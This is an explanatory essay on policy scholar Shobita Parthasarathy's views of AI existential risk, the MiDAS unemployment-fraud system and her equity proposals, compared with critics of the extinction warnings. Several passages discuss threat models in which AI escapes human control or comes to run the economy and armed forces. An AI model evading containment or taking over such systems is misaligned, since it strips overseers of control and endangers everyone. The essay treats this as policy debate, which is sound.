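# Shobita Parthasarathy on AI Existential Risk and Present Harms

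## What Parthasarathy has said about AI as an existential threat

Shobita Parthasarathy is a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, where she directs the Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program at the Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy. She works in science and technology studies, which examines how social and political choices shape technology and how technology shapes society. *Parthasarathy comments on one year of ChatGPT* (McAlpine and Wadley, 2023) describes her main interest as how innovation and innovation policy can better serve the public interest and social justice. Before ChatGPT, she wrote for the public mostly about patents, genetic testing and vaccines.

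In 2023 two open warnings brought the idea of AI as an existential risk into ordinary political debate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics replied with the distraction claim, which is that talk of extinction draws attention, money or political effort away from present harms. These are injuries AI systems already cause, such as false accusations, discrimination and intrusive surveillance. Parthasarathy writes about inequity in technology and has objected in public to picturing AI as a destroyer, but her recorded words support a narrower claim than the critics' one.

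### The two warnings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on reducing existential risks, published a letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, wrote that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity" (opening reproduced in The Philosopher & The News' *John Naughton & The AI Hype*). They asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, was still raising his concerns at a Reuters webinar that September, according to *When Push Comes to Shove in the Race for AI Systems* (Stern, 2023).

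The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, then published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. It said in one sentence that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories did not ask anyone to stop anything. In their TIME essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) recounted that more than 100 professors of AI had signed, along with scholars from other fields and executives of AI companies. The two had helped to collect the signatures as volunteers, so they were defending their own work. They explained that many of the researchers who signed feared people might build powerful AI systems they could not control, in this decade or the coming ones. The objection they had heard most often was the distraction claim.

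### Her statements in 2023

Parthasarathy discussed a halt to AI development on 10 May 2023, seven weeks after the pause letter and twenty days before the extinction statement. She and Nigel Melville, a professor at the university's Ross School of Business, were guests on "The Rise of AI", an episode of the school's podcast. According to Michigan IT's summary, *U-M Professors discuss how societal impacts compare to technological advances* (2023), they considered whether a moratorium was necessary or worthwhile, and what regulation and risk assessment might achieve. They agreed that people should be less in awe of new technology and pay more attention to its risks and benefits. Melville compared the moment to the early days of the car, before road signs were standard. Parthasarathy added that education would help prepare users and encourage accountability. Michigan IT does not report whether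 she was for or against a moratorium, and her discussing one does not show that she supported or opposed the pause letter.

Parthasarathy gave two interviews to foreign outlets that autumn. Her *Recent Work for Public Audiences* lists a 14 September article in the Brazilian newspaper *Jornal do Comércio*, whose title translates as "Technology giants meet in Washington to discuss AI", and a 2 October article in the Hungarian outlet hvg360. The Hungarian headline translates roughly as "'Like an asteroid that is going to flatten us, and we can do nothing about it': can artificial intelligence be kept in check?" The editors put the first part in quotation marks, which suggests the words are hers. Her use of the same image in English eight weeks later also suggests this, but the headline alone cannot confirm it.

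In November the University of Michigan released a video in which six of its experts talked about AI. In the university's *AI in society*, Parthasarathy explains how AI absorbs the biases of the society around it and may then perpetuate them "with a veneer of objectivity". She calls for regulation to keep biased systems from creating barriers for people of color, LGBTQ people and other marginalized groups. Her part of the discussion, as the university describes it, was entirely about present harms.

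Parthasarathy's best-known remark on the subject dates from 30 November 2023, the first anniversary of ChatGPT. The University of Michigan School of Information published it in *A year of ChatGPT* (2023), a collection of comments by Michigan experts, and the Ford School reposted it on 6 December. She said the world had "woken up to artificial intelligence" and called the resulting public discussion "incredibly important". But she cautioned against treating AI as "an asteroid coming to destroy us all", and equally against treating it as a magic wand that could get rid of every problem. AI is "made by and for humans", she said, and citizens have a crucial part in shaping it to "maximize the benefits and eliminate the harms". She was heartened by what union leaders, the Biden administration and the European Union had done to regulate AI, but thought much more remained to be done.

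UMSI quoted ten experts to mark an anniversary, and Parthasarathy was the only one who mentioned the destruction of humanity. Nobody had asked her about extinction in particular. Her colleagues talked about teaching, health care, accessibility and the Western slant of language models.

### What the asteroid comparison argues

Her argument is brief and leaves some steps unstated. Nobody designs an asteroid or profits from it, no law can change its course, and nearly everyone can only wait for it. AI is different because people make it. A particular group decides what to build, which data to use, when to release the product and who gets to use it, and its members have interests in how those decisions turn out. Laws, strikes, lawsuits and elections can all change what they do, so citizens have power over AI that they would not have over an asteroid, and they ought to use it. Parthasarathy herself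 drew the contrast with an asteroid, pointed out that humans make AI, and said we have a duty to exercise "our power to oversee" the technology. The point about particular decision-makers and their interests is an inference, though a fairly safe one because she studies how such decisions get made.

Treating AI as a magic wand has the same flaw as treating it as an existential threat, because both views leave the public as spectators. A person who expects AI to solve climate change or cure disease by itself has no more to do than a person who expects it to kill everyone. Paramveer Dhillon, an assistant professor of information, expressed some of that hope in the same set of comments, calling AI "a key driver in addressing global challenges". The advice in the May 2023 podcast to be less in awe had already hinted at the link between the two views, since awe can feed both dread and hope.

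Parthasarathy rejects fatalism here. Someone could accept every step of her argument and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five, or at one in a million. People also made nuclear weapons, and that has never been a reason to think nuclear war impossible. Parthasarathy gave no probability of extinction and no timescale, and she did not argue that advanced systems would stay under control.

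The asteroid comparison also probably fits neither of the two warnings. The extinction statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, dangers that governments try to manage, and its call for "mitigating" the risk assumes that somebody can. The pause letter asked companies to stop for six months, which assumes that people can control AI development, as they could not control an asteroid. Parthasarathy named neither document. Her remark makes better sense as a comment on a mood of resigned doom, captured in the Hungarian headline's "we can do nothing about it", than as a rebuttal of either document.

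A signatory might still object that she moves too quickly from human origin to human control. Brauner and Chan reported a fear that people would make a system they could not govern, and such a system would be as man-made as ChatGPT. The fact that people make AI shows that they can steer it while deciding what to build, but not that they can steer it afterwards. Whether they can is a technical question that she did not address in her 2023 comment. She could answer that this is a reason to regulate early, and her call for oversight of AI's "continued development" suggests as much. On early regulation, she and the signatories seem closer than the asteroid line implies.

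### Her statements since 2023

Parthasarathy has kept returning to the question of who decides. In 2024 she said that AI and other new technologies were "really energizing people" to think about the direction of science and their own part in changing it, according to the Ford School. She saw people recognizing their power, whereas the year before, in the asteroid line, she had warned against forgetting it. In May 2024 she also argued that technical fixes to AI would always lag behind new inequities without larger changes in how innovation works, according to the University of Michigan's *Prioritizing equity among the great challenges of AI* (2024).

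In March 2025, Parthasarathy told Al Jazeera that using AI to run the US government was "a very bad idea". The Ford School's *Parthasarathy on AI running the government* (2025) reprints her comment that government workers have expertise and a nuanced grasp of the issues, whereas AI "does not, in fact, 'understand' anything". She expected such a system to be of limited use and to reinforce historical biases. These remarks are thin evidence of her view on existential risk. She was talking about replacing civil servants, and although some readers may think that extinction would take a machine with real understanding, people who worry about loss of control generally worry about what a system can do, whether or not it understands.

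Parthasarathy returned to the Ross School's podcast in June 2025 with M.S. Krishnan, a business professor. Krishnan said that AI would certainly replace some roles and that everyone now has to learn to work with it: "AI will make a carpenter a better carpenter." Parthasarathy resisted the idea that everyone has to. Michigan Ross' *Episode 309 — AI Opportunities* describes her conviction that people must recognize their own agency and responsibility in dealing with AI, including their choice about whether to engage with it at all. She wanted her students to consider the limits of the data behind generative AI and its strain on the environment. When the host asked what lasting change she hoped for, she named democratized expertise and users who think critically and feel responsible for where the technology goes. As in 2023, she objected to treating the outcome as something that simply happens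 to people, though Krishnan was predicting a changed labour market rather than the end of the world.

By 2026 she was more specific about who holds the power. The Ford School's *Parthasarathy proposes people-first technology regulation* (2026) reports that in May she used her column in *Science* to argue for technology policy that takes account of harm to marginalized communities. In June she told Bloomberg that new federal rules on research funding would make it possible for "the most powerful external stakeholders today", whom she identified as "the leaders of the Big Tech companies", to sway political appointees (Ford School, *Administration rules on research put innovation at risk*, 2026). In July the White House science office proposed shifting billions of dollars from academic research to technology and AI companies. Parthasarathy pointed out to the news site STAT that most adults in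 a recent Pew survey did not trust AI companies to develop and use the technology responsibly. In remarks collected in the Ford School's *Parthasarathy comments on new White House science report* (2026), she said that science policy had failed to put social needs at its center and that this plan would make the problem worse.

The June and July 2026 remarks are about research money and bear only indirectly on existential risk. Parthasarathy's 2023 comment that AI is "made by and for humans" didn't specify which humans, and that matters. Her 2026 view is that a few company leaders have too much say and the public too little.

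Parthasarathy has no known response to the later warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human being. *Recent Media Features* lists her interview with the German broadcaster DW about voters' opposition to data centers, given in the week of the November 2026 midterm elections, but nothing on superintelligence. Her own university, the University of Michigan, held an event called "Will AI End Humanity?" on 29 October 2026. One panel was on whether existential risk is real or "unrealistic hype", and another was on who shapes AI's future, a topic that suits her. *U-M AI Summit Series* does not list her among the panelists, although it lists two colleagues from the 2023 comments and video, Nikola Banovic and Kentaro Toyama. Her absence doesn't show what she thinks, since people miss panels for many reasons.

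### Whether she has made the distraction claim

Parthasarathy is not known to have said outright that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by taking away press coverage, research funding or legislators' time. In her asteroid remark, she complained that a certain picture of AI leaves people passive, not that talk of extinction does this. Passivity would be just as bad for a campaign against extinction as for one against biased software. She also called the public discussion of 2023 "incredibly important", and that discussion included both of the warnings. She would probably have described it less warmly if she were convinced that the warnings had crowded out everything else.

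The closest statement to the claim in the Michigan material comes from Maggie Makar, an assistant professor of computer science, not from Parthasarathy. In the November 2023 video, Makar argued that today's problem is not "the looming catastrophe of sentient computers and killer robots" but the real violence that follows when social media algorithms radicalize people. Parthasarathy appears in the same video, and the University of Michigan summarizes the two one after the other, so a careless reader could easily credit her with Makar's contrast. Even Makar, as summarized, does not say that talk of sentient computers and killer robots does damage.

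The public writing that Parthasarathy lists includes no essay devoted to extinction risk. Five weeks after the extinction statement she published "Can Innovation Serve the Public Good?" in *Boston Review*, and her later titles concern bringing communities into AI, the drive to scale technology, and the view from the Global South of Asilomar, the 1975 conference that scientists have treated as a model for regulating controversial research. These choices fit equally well with a belief that extinction talk is a distraction and with having no settled opinion on the matter, since a scholar of equity and innovation would write about such subjects in any case. The *Jornal do Comércio* and hvg360 titles don't settle the question either, since neither mentions present harms. Most of her published remarks on AI's dangers are only a few sentences long, and a longer interview could still turn up in which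 she explicitly calls extinction talk a distraction from present harms.

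## The case studies and proposals behind her alternative

Parthasarathy has said little about AI doom, but she has written a good deal about how technologies hurt people, asking who suffers the harm, who profits and who gets to decide. She starts from systems that companies and governments already use, and from older technologies that resemble them, whereas many signatories of the extinction statement started from a system that did not exist yet and asked whether people could control it.

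### Forecasting from earlier technologies

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how large language models would affect society in *What's in the Chatterbox?*. These models learn from huge collections of text to predict and generate language. Parthasarathy and her six coauthors worked in the Technology Assessment Project, part of the program she directs. They studied earlier technologies and used what had happened with them to forecast the effects of language models. This method requires little knowledge of how the models work internally. It rests on the assumption that a technology's effects depend largely on who builds it and which institutions adopt it, and that these builders and institutions change slowly.

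In a one-page summary, the University of Michigan (2022) said the team expected the models to amplify "the perspectives of the already powerful" and misrepresent other people. The models would transform many occupations without replacing them, leaving humans with the more complex and risky tasks. Communities would find information that suited their own values, which might democratize knowledge but would also weaken expert authority and any shared sense of reality. The team also expected strain on the environment and more power for the technology giants, according to the Ford School's *New language-learning algorithms risk reinforcing inequalities, social fragmentation, per U-M study*.

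They correctly predicted that people would use the models widely, before most of the public had heard of them. Their forecast about jobs is harder to judge. Forecasting by analogy works only as far as the new technology resembles earlier ones. People who fear losing control of AI think that advanced systems will be able to do things no earlier technology could, which would leave historians without a precedent. Part of the disagreement over existential risk is therefore about how far history is a guide.

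### MiDAS

Parthasarathy's main AI case comes from her own state, Michigan, which began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to catch people cheating on unemployment benefits. In her May 2026 *Science* column, *"Sacrifice subjects" and a proposal for people-first technology regulation*, she points out that the system worked from the government's point of view. The state cut staff, detected five times as much fraud and collected very high penalties.

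Michigan badly needed money when its unemployment agency hired private vendors to build a system for finding overpayments. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, an explainer for Parthasarathy's program, recounts that unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% and that by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

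According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies, automatically decided whether they had committed fraud, and then began collecting by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. It ran on logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules that programmers write in advance. It could find people guilty of fraud solely because they failed to return a questionnaire or ticked certain multiple-choice answers, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Parthasarathy uses the term loosely when she calls the system "AI-enabled", since it had little in common with the systems that worried people in 2023. It did its damage because officials let it accuse people and take their money without anyone checking its decisions.

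Grant Bauserman, after whom the class action is named, had drawn benefits for about six months. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had deceived it and owed $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

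Parthasarathy says MiDAS flagged 40,000 people, which is close to the state's February 2017 estimate of about 50,000 cases affecting about 40,000 residents (State of Michigan, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). The final count that August, in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), was higher, with fraud allegations against 49,910 people between October 2013 and August 2015. Officials had reviewed 40,195 cases that the computer decided by itself and reversed 85% of the fraud findings. Carr gives an error rate of 93%, but that comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

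The 2017 review also covered 22,589 cases in which the computer flagged possible fraud and then passed the file to a human investigator. Officials reversed 44% of those fraud findings too. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but it was still appalling. The agency also said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, MiDAS was often correct about the overpayment and wrong about the intent, which the fraud charge depended on.

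Her figures on compensation are less accurate. She is right about the $20 million settlement and roughly right about the nine years. The plaintiffs sued in 2015, and the court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). But Parthasarathy adds $20.5 million from the state legislature. The House Fiscal Agency's *FY 2021-22 and FY 2022-23 Supplemental Appropriations* (2022) lists $20 million for payments under the settlement itself, drawn from a penalty and interest account, and AP's *Michigan to pay $20M to people wrongly accused of fraud* also describes the legislature's money as funding the settlement. She seems to have counted one payment twice. She may also have had in mind the refunds of more than $20.8 million that the agency was making in 2017, which did not come from the legislature's settlement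 money.

She calls the settlement "a paltry sum for each individual". About 3,200 people shared it, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer, Michael Pitt, told Bridge Michigan (2024) that every member of the class would get back more than 100% of their losses, and that those who had suffered a traumatic event would get substantially more. Pitt had an interest in defending the deal because he negotiated it, but "paltry" is still a harsh description. The people left out have a stronger complaint. According to the State of Michigan (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court in 2019 limited the class to claimants who first had money taken on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded many people MiDAS had accused earlier.

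That ruling supports Parthasarathy's larger point about lawsuits. She opens the column with the juries that in March 2026 found Meta and YouTube liable for injuries to users, and warns against relying on such victories because lawsuits are slow and expensive, begin only after the damage, and help only people who can prove a direct injury. Her claim that regulation with "holistic risk evaluation" would have prevented the Michigan affair is more doubtful. Sander Levin, then a Michigan congressman, said in 2016 that running the system without human decisions had violated federal law. If he was right, federal law already prohibited what Michigan did, but no one enforced it in time.

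### Sacrifice subjects

Parthasarathy calls the victims of MiDAS "sacrifice subjects". She adapts the term from the writer Steve Lerner's "sacrifice zones", the areas around heavy industry and military bases where poor people and people of color live with worse health so that the country can have factories and defenses. Often they have neither consented to this nor been compensated. Sacrifice subjects are similarly harmed by innovation without proper governance, but they need not live in the same place.

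Their losses build on one another. Carr describes claimants who lost their benefits, then their wages, then a car or a home, and who were still failing credit checks years after the state fixed the system. A false accusation that lasted a few months could keep someone from renting a flat a decade later.

Parthasarathy is also concerned about people who are harmed by several technologies at once. A disabled person may depend on a device whose maker goes out of business, and then look for work through hiring software that discriminates against disabled applicants. A Black worker may lose compensation for an injury because the spirometer, which measures lung capacity, is built on the false assumption that Black people have weaker lungs. The same worker may live under heavy police surveillance and near a data center that raises the price of electricity. A regulator who examines each product separately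 sees several modest problems and misses their combined effect on one person.

It is a good argument, but MiDAS illustrates only part of it. The accused had certainly all claimed unemployment benefits, but Parthasarathy doesn't break them down by race, income or disability. She relies on separate examples for the overlap of several technologies. These make it plausible that the harms pile up on the same people, but don't show how often that happens.

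### Scale and Asilomar

In September 2025, Parthasarathy criticized the belief that a standard product for everyone is the best route to equity in her first *Science* column. The Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy's "Expert Voices" column in Science* (2025) quotes her description of technologies as "sociotechnical systems", which work properly only if people's habits, laws, infrastructure and even geography support them. One of her examples is One Laptop per Child, an MIT Media Lab project to give cheap computers to children in poor countries. The computers broke often, were hard to repair and needed electricity that many places had only intermittently. Another is the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood and reads less accurately on darker skin. Its makers had built an assumption about the user into the device, and mass production spread the flaw everywhere.

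Parthasarathy thinks the 1975 Asilomar conference taught scientists the wrong lesson. In 1974, molecular biologists who were worried about new methods of recombining DNA temporarily stopped the work themselves, and the next year they met in Asilomar, California, to discuss safety. In her January 2025 editorial, summarized in the Ford School's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), she wrote that the conference reinforced the idea that only people with the relevant scientific expertise should guide regulation and that "physical risks should be the primary concern". The participants did not foresee the later disputes over crop patents and farmers' livelihoods, which governments in the Global South had to face. Some of those governments responded with moratoria and bans.

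The Ford School's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025), which reports on a talk she gave that February, incorrectly states that only scientists attended the 1975 Asilomar conference. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) counts a small group of lawyers, physicians, journalists and officials among the 140 to 150 people there. Her argument still holds because molecular biologists dominated the meeting.

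She gave that talk in a session called "Who is in the room when we talk about AI?" There is a clear parallel with 2023, when experts again called for a halt and named a physical danger. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, had also borrowed the conference's name for its Asilomar AI principles. Parthasarathy is not known to have applied her argument to the pause letter or the extinction statement, so applying it to them is an inference. Nor would the argument show that the experts were wrong about the danger, since biologists who overlook farmers can still be right about how to contain a microbe.

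### The program with Jared Katzman

Parthasarathy set out her remedies most fully with Jared Katzman, a doctoral student at Michigan's School of Information. Both wrote for a group of experts convened by the National Academy of Sciences, according to the Ford School's *Prioritizing equity among the great challenges of AI, says Parthasarathy* (2024). They published a short essay in 2024 and a longer book chapter. In the chapter, *Bringing Power In*, they argue that the usual remedies for unfair AI do not change who holds power. For example, engineers add more dark-skinned faces to a dataset, and the police then use a more accurate camera to watch the same public housing. Companies also set up ethics teams and dismiss them when money gets tight.

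In their own program, funders or engineers would ask a community about its worst problems before building anything, then use the answer to decide what to develop. Their model is a project in Pittsburgh, where computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University went to community meetings and heard residents complain about pollution from a nearby factory. The residents had failed to get officials to act because they could not produce enough data. The researchers built prototypes, revised them in response to residents' comments, and ended up with a system that combined reports of bad smells, images of smoke, air-quality readings and wind data. Residents took the results to the Environmental Protection Agency, which agreed to review the factory. Its parent company announced the closure later that year, though the data may not have caused it.

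Products that companies develop in the ordinary way would undergo an equity impact assessment, a review of how a technology would affect disadvantaged groups in actual use, before reaching the market. Parthasarathy and Katzman compare it to the environmental review of a construction project. Assessors would examine the data and the algorithm, as well as who would use the system, on whom, and with what training. They cite New York, where the state's technology office studied facial recognition in schools and concluded that even an accurate system would violate students' civil rights. The state banned facial recognition in schools, a result that an accuracy test alone could not have produced. But the office was judging one use of a technology already on sale, which is easier than judging a new product with many possible uses.

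In the 2024 essay, they also call for governments to prohibit technologies that disproportionately harm marginalized communities. They do not say how disproportionate the harm must be, or whether large benefits to the same communities could outweigh it. Elsewhere, they criticize New York City's law on hiring software for defining its audits so vaguely that companies can shop for lenient auditors. Their proposed ban would invite the same problem until someone specified the threshold.

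Parthasarathy's example of an institution that could do this work is ANSES, the French agency that assesses risks in food, the environment and the workplace. She discloses that she sits on its Scientific Council. ANSES used to ask outside specialists for purely technical opinions. In 2022 it set up a department of social scientists, who review research and interview the people affected. It has since published an opinion on new genomic techniques that covered their social and political implications, and has invited poultry farmers to discuss how to control bird flu without killing whole flocks. She reports that the French government and private actors have used the genomics opinion in policy discussions, but does not say that it changed any decision. None of her examples from ANSES concerns AI, and she calls the venture "still new".

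### Do the cases support the distraction claim?

The cases show that officials and companies neglected serious harm, but not that talk of extinction was the reason. Michigan stopped relying on MiDAS alone to decide fraud cases in August 2015, more than seven years before the pause letter, and agreed to settle the lawsuit in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Scientists knew for years that pulse oximeters misread darker skin, but health ministries took notice only after 2020, when an anthropologist raised the alarm and physicians confirmed the problem. Parthasarathy's own explanations predate the panic about AI. She says governments wanted savings, feared that oversight would "stifle" innovation, and did not ask the people affected.

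She comes closest to the distraction claim in her book chapter with Katzman. They write that the discussion of existential risk frustrated civic technology leaders, who had warned for years about bias and other harms, and that compared with worries about existential risk, "their concerns have had little impact". They attribute this to civic groups having very little money and working apart from the places where people build technology and make policy, rather than to the discussion of existential risk. They add that some civic leaders signed the "existential risk letter" to win attention for their own concerns, which suggests that the alarm could draw attention to those concerns as well as compete with them. They date that letter to March 2023 and attribute it to the chief executives of major technology companies, so they seem to have merged the pause letter with the extinction statement of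 two months later. Neither the 2024 essay nor the 2026 column mentions extinction.

### Rare catastrophes and the cost of going slowly

An equity impact assessment would probably miss a rare catastrophic failure. Assessors would look for patterns in the history of similar technologies and the experience of people who live with them, and a disaster that has never happened would appear in neither. The proposed ban covers disproportionate harm, so it would not apply to an accident that killed everyone, because no group would be harmed disproportionately. People who fear loss of control also worry about what a system might do during training or testing, and a review before sale comes too late to prevent that.

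Parthasarathy and Katzman want to keep technical testing and add social review. They say it is "not enough" to make developers disclose the results of "red team" tests, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. A regulator with the power to keep a product off the market would be useful against both present harms and existential risks. Assessors who asked who checks the machine's decisions, and what happens when it is wrong, would have caught the problems with MiDAS. The same questions are worth asking about a far more capable system, but people who understand how that system behaves would still have to answer them.

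Going slowly also has drawbacks, and Parthasarathy and Katzman admit in the 2024 essay that design led by communities may be slower and harder to scale. With MiDAS, a delay would have cost the state some revenue and spared tens of thousands of people from harm. The pulse oximeter is a harder case. If regulators had kept it off the market until it read every skin tone equally well, some patients would have avoided a false reading, but others would have had no reading at all. Parthasarathy and Katzman hope that AI will make cancer screening more accurate, and a delay would make poor patients wait for that along with everyone else. It is also unclear how a neighborhood could help design a language model meant for the whole world, the way Pittsburgh residents helped design an air monitor for one factory.

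The communities would bear some of the burden. Parthasarathy and Katzman warn that researchers and regulators may overwhelm them with requests, pay them badly or invite them only for show. They insist on fair pay and the right to refuse. But if bad experiences lead a community to refuse, the assessors would lack the knowledge they most need.

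## How her position compares with other critics of the existential-risk agenda

Parthasarathy mostly asks who gets to decide about a technology. The critics who responded to the extinction statement in 2023 focused more on whether AI could kill everyone, how the warning would affect public debate, and what its signatories stood to gain. They agreed that present harms deserved more attention but disagreed about much else, and some have since changed their minds.

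### Could AI cause human extinction?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, and three coauthors, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, made the most detailed case that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, though not impossible. They identified three ways one species has wiped out another: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the climate or habitat. They argued that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and buildings. It could do without them only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories by themselves. Each step toward that would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene. AI could kill on a huge scale only if someone gave it control of the weapons.

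Checkpoints help only if people stop at them, and Brauner and Chan, who defended the extinction statement in TIME, gave a reason to doubt that people would. Competition gives companies an incentive to replace expensive workers with AI and to skimp on safety tests. Every step would make money for someone, so companies could carry on without anyone being tricked into it, until AI ran much of the economy and the armed forces.

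Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also called the risk low. He wrote in Undark in 2023 that there was no obvious path from models that predict the next word to a machine that could form hostile intentions or escape every attempt to contain it. The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI organization fast.ai and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded to the statement on the day it came out with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They conceded that recent progress had perhaps made AI more likely to wipe out humanity one day, but they thought that even most signatories expected this to take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee.

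Lazar now thinks truly transformative AI may be much closer. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), he sees a "non-trivial prospect" of it arriving within a decade, probably with a design much like that of existing systems. Older language models spent the same amount of computation on every word and could not easily abandon a bad line of reasoning. Newer reasoning models can work longer on a hard step and backtrack, which removes much of the limit he had seen on their ability. He doesn't conclude that extinction is likely, and he criticizes much of the theory of existential risk for treating the outcome as if the technology alone determined it.

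Narayanan, by contrast, argued with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and that utopians and doomsayers both wrongly treat it as something like a separate species, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply, disputes both that advanced AI would spread slowly through society and that people could manage the risk by controlling AI without also giving it the right goals.

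Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, reject the idea that AI poses an existential risk. In *AI Causes Real Harm* (Scientific American, February 2024), they wrote that language models have no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason", and that all-powerful rogue machines are a fantasy. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender said of artificial superintelligence, "I think it's never gonna happen!" They also discussed a coding test on which the best score had risen from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Hanna objected that such tests reveal little about real work, and Bender said that the answers might have been in the training data. Those are reasonable doubts about one test, but they fall far short of showing that superintelligence will never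 exist, and the claim that models cannot reason has become harder to defend since 2024.

### Do the warnings do harm?

Calo stated the distraction claim most plainly. In theory, he wrote, society can deal with immediate and distant dangers together, but "in practice, money and attention are finite". He thought the signatories had partly admitted this by using the word "priority". Richards and colleagues added that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They also claimed that putting existential risk first may weaken efforts against known harms, but not the reverse. For example, limits on the open release of models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

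Richards and colleagues also compared AI to an asteroid, some months before or after Parthasarathy did. They wrote that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable, and concentrates instead on clean energy and other pressing problems. Parthasarathy used her comparison to argue that people can control AI, whatever the odds of disaster. The argument from Richards and colleagues works only for readers who already agree that an AI catastrophe is about as improbable as an asteroid strike, and the signatories did not.

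Richards and colleagues conceded that talk of rogue AI could at least interest policymakers in AI safety. They wanted some research on extreme risks to continue, and objected only to making extinction a global priority. Hanna and Bender were harsher in Scientific American, accusing corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators toward imaginary scenarios. They pointed to the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that the two considered toothless.

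In May 2026 Bender and Hanna complained on their podcast about a panel Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on AI's existential threat. Hanna noted that Sanders mentioned data centers and labor but spent most of the event on doom. She also thought that one panelist, David Krueger, talked so much about autonomous machines that he shifted responsibility away from the people who decide which critical systems to connect to AI. Of all these critics' arguments, this is the closest to Parthasarathy's objection to the asteroid picture. But it doesn't fit Krueger very well, since Bender admitted that he seemed to hold the technology companies responsible.

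Lazar has turned against the distraction claim. In 2023 he and his coauthors warned that a focus on rogue AI might worsen dangers that are more likely, and said that harms already under way "should be our priority". By 2025 he was calling the idea that attention is fixed, so that future risks draw it away from current harms, "wrong on every level". He argued that the attention a cause gets depends partly on its advocates' skill, and that only evidence can show whether two causes compete or help each other. He also pointed out that researchers had warned early about discriminatory algorithms, and credited them with keeping the damage smaller than it might have been, which means that people who now work on present harms were once warning about future ones.

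He is right that Calo's premise doesn't settle the matter. Attention is finite, but the share of it that goes to AI can grow.

### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

Calo saw two reasons why AI companies might talk about extinction. A hypothetical threat is cheap to address, since a company can pay for a few white papers, workshops and donations, whereas reducing bias, job losses and environmental damage would be expensive. Warning of extinction also advertises the product, because a machine that could end humanity must be very powerful. Bender made a similar argument to the BBC in May 2026. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes the companies' alarms as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

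Other critics were more generous about the signatories. Calo knew many of them and believed most were sincere. Richards and colleagues thought the same of most researchers who raise the alarm, but said these researchers hadn't considered the effects of doing so in public. Lazar and colleagues were suspicious mainly of the industry leaders among the signatories, whom they compared to people who want to sell fire and also run the fire brigade. These leaders had proposed regulations that would strengthen their own position.

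They also argued from the signatories' behavior, saying that industry leaders who truly believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centers at once. Richards and colleagues similarly asked why researchers who found the risk plausible didn't want to stop all AI research. But someone can take a 5% chance of disaster seriously without wanting to stop everything, and a company may fear that if it stops alone, a less careful rival will continue.

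The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, doesn't discuss extinction by name in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The report attacks what it calls the mythology of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that companies use the term to make one future look imminent and inevitable, and to silence criticism. The institute says its case against the industry holds whether or not the technology works well, so it doesn't need to settle how capable AI will become.

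By 2025 Calo was worried about a different argument, that AI is too complicated and moves too fast to regulate. In ICDS's interview *Playing the shell game with technology*, he says the people who sell AI have persuaded American policymakers of this. He thinks many of them have a huge profit motive for saying so, and for warning that regulation would let China take the lead. He doesn't mention extinction in the interview.

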